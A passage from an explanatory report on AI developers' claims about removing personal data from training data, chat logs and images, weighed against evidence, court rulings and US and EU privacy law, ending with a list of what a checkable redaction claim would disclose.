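Coarse pixelation resists this attack because it discards information. If the software divides a face of 100 by 100 pixels into eight rows of eight blocks and gives each block its average colour, it reduces 10,000 pixels to 64 colours. Many different faces would produce the same 64 colours, so the attacker cannot tell which face is the right one. Adding noise to the blocks gave similar protection. A black box over the face is safest because it leaves nothing to recover.

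The attack assumes that the attacker knows the blurring software, its settings and the blurred area. That is a strong assumption, though some datasets come with the code that produced them. Anyone who downloads DataComp CommonPool can switch the blurring off, so no attack is needed.

Safer redaction methods make images slightly less useful for training. Models trained on blurred faces performed best, those trained on pixelated faces did slightly worse in most tasks, and black boxes reduced performance the most, mainly in models that estimate body poses. Mahloujifar and colleagues therefore recommend coarse pixelation, with or without noise.

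Pixelation is weaker when an attacker only has to choose among a few possibilities. The attacker can pixelate known examples the same way and see which one the published image most resembles. This worked on simple handwritten digits but less well on photographed house numbers. It could also help identify a face if the attacker already suspects that it belongs to one of ten colleagues, but the digit tests do not show how well it would work on faces. According to Mahloujifar and colleagues, two studies from 2016 had recognised pixelated images in a similar way, but with finer pixelation and only a handful of options.

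Scrambling a face is not a reliable way to anonymise it. *Fantômas* (2022), a study of whether anonymised faces can be rebuilt, describes how an attacker can defeat methods that rearrange pixels or blocks. If the software always uses the same rearrangement, the attacker can learn it from example images and reverse it.

All these tests concern only the face. Mahloujifar and colleagues give the example of a footballer whose face has been cropped out of a photograph but whose team shirt and number still identify him.

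## What developers claim and what the evidence supports

Few large AI developers promise that nobody could identify the people in their data. They more often say they reduce personal data, remove identifiers or de-identify conversations. Some of these claims need far more evidence than others, even though they sound alike.

| Claim | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|
| The developer reduces personal data | Counts of personal data in a random sample before and after filtering |
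| The developer removes identifiers | Recall for each listed type, measured on the developer's own data |
| The data is de-identified | The same, plus proof that nothing links a record to a user's account |
| The data is anonymous | Serious attempts at re-identification that show an insignificant chance of naming anyone |
| The model does not reveal personal data | Extraction attacks, with the number of outputs checked and the recall of the check |

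### Reducing personal data

OpenAI usually makes the weakest of these claims. Its *How your data is used to improve model performance* (March 2026) says the company takes "steps to reduce the amount of personal information" in its training datasets before using them. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, the company excludes websites known to gather large amounts of personal data, filters what remains, deletes duplicates and trains its models to avoid answering requests for private details. OpenAI's *Training data summary pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* says some of the data may still include personal information.

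Meta's 2024 Llama 3 paper describes filters meant to remove websites likely to contain a lot of personally identifiable information. Google makes a similarly modest claim about Gemma 4.

OpenAI's statements that its filters reduce personal data are probably true, because even a filter that removed one phone number in a hundred would satisfy them. OpenAI does not say how much its filters remove, and outsiders cannot do the kind of count they did with FineWeb2.

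Some of OpenAI's steps, such as excluding people-search websites, do not depend on a detector. Excluding a site removes every name, address and list of relatives on it, along with details for which no detector has a category. OpenAI uses a detector to filter ordinary pages, but it does not aim to remove all personal information from them. It says its models may learn from personal information how names and addresses work in language, and who public figures are. The name of a private person in a local news story could therefore remain in the training data even if every step works as intended.

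### Removing identifiers

Microsoft told users of its Copilot chatbot in 2024 that it would remove details such as names, phone numbers and addresses from their data before training on it. When Anthropic asked consumers in August 2025 to let it train on their chats, it said it would use automated tools to filter or obfuscate sensitive data.

Virtually all companies that sell workplace files and emails to AI developers claim that no PII goes into AI models, according to a November 2026 WIRED report quoted in EPIC's *AI Companies Really, Really Want to Buy Your Work Files and Emails*. EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, is a US campaign group that has filed a court brief on behalf of flight attendants, whose union objects. EPIC's general counsel, Mayu Tobin-Miyaji, doubts that anonymising can fully remove the privacy problems.

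Developers who say "we remove names" may mean that their software tries to remove names or that it succeeds. The second claim is false if even one name remains, and at least one did in most of the police reports that Walia and colleagues ran through the Privacy Filter. Work emails may be even harder to redact because they are full of nicknames, signatures and references to colleagues by first name.

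No realistic check could establish that a large collection contains no PII. If reviewers read 3,000 random files and find none, as many as one in 1,000 files could still contain an identifier, or up to 10,000 files in a sale of ten million. A seller could honestly report the sample and this upper limit, but that is a much weaker claim than "no PII".

OpenAI's *Privacy Designed With Intelligence* also advertises that the company's detector, Privacy Filter, "Goes far beyond standard tools available in the market". Independent tests partly support this claim. The filter usually outscored other specialised detectors, but it did not always outscore general language models. A detector can also be much better than its competitors and still miss a lot of personal data.

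The published scores also don't measure what happens to ChatGPT conversations, because they are for the version of the filter that OpenAI released, and OpenAI uses a fine-tuned version in its own work. Fine-tuning may have improved recall on chats considerably, as it did on SPY, but it could also have made the filter leave more text unredacted.

### People who read ChatGPT conversations

In September 2026, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate its replies. The contractors may see a whole conversation, but not the username. OpenAI told the outlet that it tries to remove personal information before reviewers see a prompt, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. Leaked documents and real prompts supported this. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve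 its models.

The report is good evidence that reviewers see sensitive material, but it does not show how often they see it or that a detector failed each time. For example, if a user describes an illness without naming anyone, the text is sensitive but contains no listed identifier, so a detector built like the Privacy Filter would leave it in by design.

OpenAI promises to delete a chat within 30 days after a user clears it, unless the chat has already been "de-identified and disassociated from your account" or the company must keep it for security or legal reasons. Disassociation cuts the link between a chat and an account. It needs no detector, so it can work every time. De-identification has to remove whatever users wrote about themselves, so it fails when the detection software misses something.

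Imperfect de-identification can reduce a user's control over text that still identifies her. Suppose a woman tells ChatGPT that she is the only vet on her island and that her husband Ben drinks. OpenAI cuts the link to her account, and its filter masks "Ben", but any islander who read the chat would still know whose husband it was about. If she then deletes the chat, the de-identified copy may survive, and she cannot easily get access to it or have it deleted. Article 11 of the GDPR releases an organisation from most access and deletion requests if it can show that it is unable to identify the person, unless that person supplies details that make identification possible. She may no longer have those details once she has deleted her own copy.

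Google had a similar rule for its Gemini chatbot in 2025. The company kept human-reviewed conversations for up to three years, separately from the user's account, even if the user deleted the originals.

Users can avoid much of this risk by opting out of training, a protection that does not depend on any detector. OpenAI also excludes business accounts from training by default. Staff and contractors may still read an opted-out chat to investigate abuse, answer a support request or handle a legal matter. The company asks users not to enter sensitive information they would not want anyone to review.

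### What "de-identified" means in US law

The privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) defines "de-identified" for American health records and sets out two ways to meet that definition.

The list route requires a hospital or insurer to remove 18 types of identifier. They include names, phone numbers, full-face photographs, most places smaller than a state, and all parts of a date except the year. The organisation must also have no actual knowledge that somebody could use the remaining information to identify the patient.

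The expert route requires a person with suitable statistical knowledge to determine that the risk of identification is "very small", a threshold the rule does not quantify. The expert must consider what an expected recipient could learn by combining the records with other available information, and document the methods and results.

The list route is stricter than the lists that detectors use, because its last item covers any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code. Official guidance gives the example of a patient whose record lists their occupation as current president of a state university. Being the only vet on an island would probably count too.

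The list route also makes no allowance for misses. The rule requires the organisation to remove the identifiers, so a detector with 98 per cent recall fails on every record in which a name survives. A hospital that wants to release millions of free-text notes without reading them therefore has good reason to choose the expert route, where a measured miss rate can be used as evidence of how large the risk is.

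HIPAA covers health providers, insurers and companies that handle records for them, but it does not normally cover what people tell a consumer chatbot about their health. California's consumer privacy law is broader, and it treats information as de-identified only if a business cannot reasonably link it to a particular consumer, takes measures to keep it that way and publicly commits not to re-identify it. That is close to what European lawyers call anonymous. OpenAI does not say on its help page which standard it applies to chats it keeps, so a user cannot tell whether "de-identified" means that the chats can no longer be linked to them or only that the chats went through a de-identification process.

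### Twenty million chat logs

In 2025 a US court had to decide how well de-identification protects ChatGPT users. The New York Times and other publishers had sued OpenAI for training on their articles, and they wanted chat logs to see how often ChatGPT reproduced those articles. In May, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve logs it would otherwise have deleted, a duty that ended in September. The publishers asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million with identifiers removed.

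OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations, arguing that more than 99.99 per cent of the sample had nothing to do with the case. Wang rejected this in November 2025 and ordered the company to produce the whole de-identified sample. She considered users adequately protected by the de-identification and the court's existing protective order, which limits who may see the logs and what they may do with them. She refused to reconsider in December, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026.

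OpenAI had told the court that its de-identification was thorough, and the judge used that description as a reason to order disclosure. But the company's objection that users would still lose privacy was reasonable, because de-identified conversations can contain enough detail to identify someone.

Neither judge had to find that the logs were anonymous, and neither required the redaction to reach a particular recall. A rough calculation suggests how many conversations may still contain identifiers. The French service compar:IA flags about 5 per cent of its conversations as likely to contain personal or sensitive information. At that rate, 20 million ChatGPT logs would include a million such conversations. If redaction left an identifier in 2 per cent of those, 20,000 would still contain one; at 10 per cent, 100,000 would. The true number before redaction is probably higher than a million,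 since compar:IA's users know that the service publishes their conversations, while ChatGPT's users expected privacy.

The protective order makes those remaining identifiers less dangerous. Only a limited group of lawyers and experts sees them, and these people are working on copyright and have little reason to look anyone up. The same logs, with the same redaction, would pose a greater risk on a public website.

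### Calling data anonymous

Anthropic had no protective order when it published its interviews with professionals, and researchers soon matched some of the interviews to people or publications. Anthropic's description of the redaction as a courtesy is consistent with those results. The participants had also agreed to publication.

The participants' understanding of what they agreed to is still disputed. A scientist may consent to the release of a transcript because she expects readers not to learn her name, and then say things about her colleagues that she would not have said under her own name. Her consent makes the release easier to defend but does not anonymize the transcript.

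OpenAI describes its detector, Privacy Filter, as an aid to redaction, "not an anonymization, compliance, or a safety guarantee". A developer who cites the filter as proof that a dataset is anonymous therefore contradicts OpenAI. The company lists misuses such as assuming that any text the filter left unmarked is safe to release, or relying on the default settings without testing them on the texts to be redacted. For medical, legal, financial and other sensitive work, it advises developers to keep people involved in the review.

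In the EU, whether data is personal can depend on who holds it, as the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the regulator for EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told people that Deloitte would receive their data.

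The court held that an opinion is information about the person who expresses it. It also held that coded comments are not necessarily personal data for a recipient who cannot reasonably find out who wrote them. The SRB still had to inform the commenters, because that duty arose when it collected the comments, and it knew who they were at that point.

In *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, Constantin (2026) applies the ruling to chatbots. The duty to tell users lies with the company that collects their data, so OpenAI still has that duty if it removes usernames from the chats it gives its contractors. It is less clear whether those chats are personal data for the contractors. A whole conversation may mention an employer, a town and a rare illness, and web-searching agents have made it easy to combine such details. The ruling depends on the means a recipient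 could reasonably use to identify someone, so as those means improve, fewer chats will count as anonymous for anyone who holds them.

### Calling a model anonymous

A trained model has to pass a separate test. The EDPB set it out in its Opinion 28/2024, which it adopted in December 2024 at the request of Ireland's regulator. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if both of these chances are insignificant:

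- the chance that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model;
- the chance that someone could obtain such data by asking the model questions, whether on purpose or by accident.

Regulators assess developers' claims about protecting personal data case by case. They can ask how the developer selected and filtered the data, what it did during training to limit memorisation, and how well the model resisted attacks such as membership inference and reconstruction. Filtering supports a developer's claim but is not sufficient without tests of the finished model.

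Public evidence on that test is incomplete. The larger Pythia models would have difficulty passing it because they reproduced contact details from their training data. In its results for Gemma 3, Google left out the figures needed to judge how small the risk is.

OpenAI says that its models "do not store or retain copies of the data", though it does not claim that they are anonymous. It compares ChatGPT to a teacher who can explain ideas without repeating the books word for word. This is a fair description of how training usually works, because training adjusts numbers in the model and does not save files. But a model can still reproduce people's contact details from those numbers, as ChatGPT did in 2023, and the lack of a stored copy does not help those people.

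On the same page, OpenAI acknowledges that answers may include personal information about people who appear many times on the public internet, such as public figures. Repetition increases the risk, but Borkar and colleagues found that even a single mention of an email address is not always safe. Their model was far smaller and older than the ones behind ChatGPT, so the finding is a reason to test the newer models but weak evidence of how often they leak.

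People can ask OpenAI to remove their data, which OpenAI describes as removing verifiable personal data "from model outputs". A filter on ChatGPT's answers can do that without changing what the model has memorised. A successful request therefore means that ChatGPT will probably not reveal the data, but it doesn't show whether someone could still extract it from the model.

### How regulators weigh filtering

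Developers can still lawfully train on data that is not anonymous in the EU if they have a legal basis. OpenAI, like many private developers, relies on legitimate interests. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft adopted in July, explain three conditions for using this basis: the developer or someone else must have a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and the interests of the people in the data must not outweigh it.

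Redaction matters most in that last weighing, and the EDPB treats it as one mitigation among several. Before collecting data, a developer can consider synthetic data, set narrow criteria, and exclude websites that typically contain certain kinds of data or clearly object to scraping. Afterwards, it can apply "syntax-based filtering", in practice pattern matching, and replace or anonymise personal data where feasible. It can also limit what the model memorises and make it easier for people to exercise their rights. The draft's summary sets no minimum recall for these measures.

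FineWeb's removal of email and IP addresses would qualify as a syntax-based filter. This would count somewhat in a developer's favor, but a developer that did nothing else would have skipped most of the listed measures.

The GDPR is stricter about special categories of data, such as health, religion and sexual orientation, and in principle prohibits processing them. The EDPB thinks an earlier court ruling, *GC and Others*, may help developers who collect such data incidentally, if they take measures to prevent its collection and spread. PII detectors are poorly suited to that task. None of the four that Larson and Leach tested on scanned forms had a category for health or religion, so a developer would have to exclude sources or use a differently trained classifier.

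*Large language models and data protection*, a 2024 explainer by the campaign group Privacy International, argues that indiscriminate scraping cannot pass the balancing test. One of its reasons is that before 2022 people could not have expected developers to train language models on what they wrote online. Better detectors would not answer this objection, because it concerns the collection of the text, which happens before any redaction.

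Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has the most direct influence on developers because many of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters there. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) covers five years of voluntary talks with companies about AI products. The DPC wants developers to build data protection into a product from the earliest stage and to identify significant risks before launching it in Europe. It separately addresses transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation and children.

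Meta paused its plan to train AI on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts in 2024 at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). Before going ahead in May 2025, it improved its notices and objection form and updated its protective measures, which included de-identification and filters on training data and outputs. The DPC also required Meta to report in October 2025 on how effective and appropriate the measures were. This requirement matters most for redaction because it obliges a developer to evaluate its filters instead of merely listing them.

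In the same month, the higher regional court in Cologne rejected an urgent request to stop Meta's AI training. It counted de-identification among the measures that made the training less intrusive.

### The developers' case

Developers can reasonably argue from these decisions that filtering lowers exposure and that the law seldom requires perfection. The GDPR requires appropriate measures and sets no recall figure. HIPAA's Safe Harbor method allows no missed identifiers, but a hospital can use Expert Determination instead. Requiring perfect recall would also destroy much of the data's value, because the only sure way to remove every name is to remove nearly all the text.

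Several imperfect safeguards can also greatly reduce the amount of extractable personal data when combined. In the earlier example of a corpus with 100 million items of personal data, an attacker could extract a million of them if there were no filters. A training filter with 98 per cent recall cuts that number to 20,000. If an output filter then catches 80 per cent of those, 4,000 remain, a 250-fold reduction.

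If both filters use the same detector, they will miss mostly the same items, and nearly all of the 20,000 would get through. The attacker would still obtain only about one-fiftieth of what an unfiltered corpus would have yielded. Critics who point only to the items that get through ignore this large benefit.

The argument does not excuse developers from measuring how much their filters miss. Article 5 of the GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate compliance. A developer that does not know whether its filter misses 2 or 20 per cent of names can hardly demonstrate that the filter is appropriate, and a regulator cannot judge whether it is.

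### What a checkable claim would disclose

Outsiders can check a redaction claim only if the developer makes it specific enough to be wrong. That requires the following details:

- the data covered, such as web pages or consumer chats, with dates, and whether redaction happens before storage, human review or training;
- the types of identifier the detector looks for and the types it leaves, including its rule for public figures;
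- the version and settings of the detector in actual use, and what replaces the items it marks;
- recall and precision for each type on a random, labelled sample of that same data, with the sample size, the matching rule and the source of the labels;
- the share of documents, and if possible of people, with at least one surviving identifier;
- separate recall for languages, name origins and formats that detectors often miss;
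- for data described as anonymous, the results of re-identification attempts, including the date, the AI model and the budget;
- for a trained model, the attacks tried, the number of outputs checked, the recall of that check and whether the test included repeated passages;
- who can read the redacted data, how long the developer keeps it and whether anyone holds a key that links it to accounts.

For images, the developer would also have to break down missed faces by face size and skin tone, and say what it did about captions, visible text and location tags. CommonPool's developers did publish their face detector's recall, so outsiders could estimate how many faces it would miss.

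A developer can give most of this information in a short statement. Suppose it reports that two reviewers read 3,000 random chats from its June training data and found that they had originally contained 1,200 direct identifiers. The filter had removed 1,164 of them, and the 36 it missed were in 30 chats. Its recall is 97 per cent, with a plausible range of about 96 to 98 per cent if misses are independent. One per cent of the chats still contain a direct identifier, with a plausible range of about 0.7 to 1.4 per cent. In 20 million chats, that would be about 200,000, and readers could judge whether that number is acceptable.

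Developers have reason to be reluctant, because attackers might learn what to look for if the types of data that a filter misses are published. However, OpenAI already publishes the Privacy Filter's failures in detail, including its difficulty with spelled-out digits, and anyone can download the filter and probe it. Overall failure rates for a closed system would give attackers less information.

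The legal risk of disclosure is harder to dismiss. A company that announces 200,000 exposed chats risks lawsuits, while a competitor that takes no measurements and says only that it "takes steps to reduce" personal data has made no such admission. As long as disclosure is voluntary, the vaguer statement is safer to publish. Regulators could change this by requiring the same figures from every developer, or by collecting them in confidence, as the DPC did when it asked Meta to evaluate its own safeguards.
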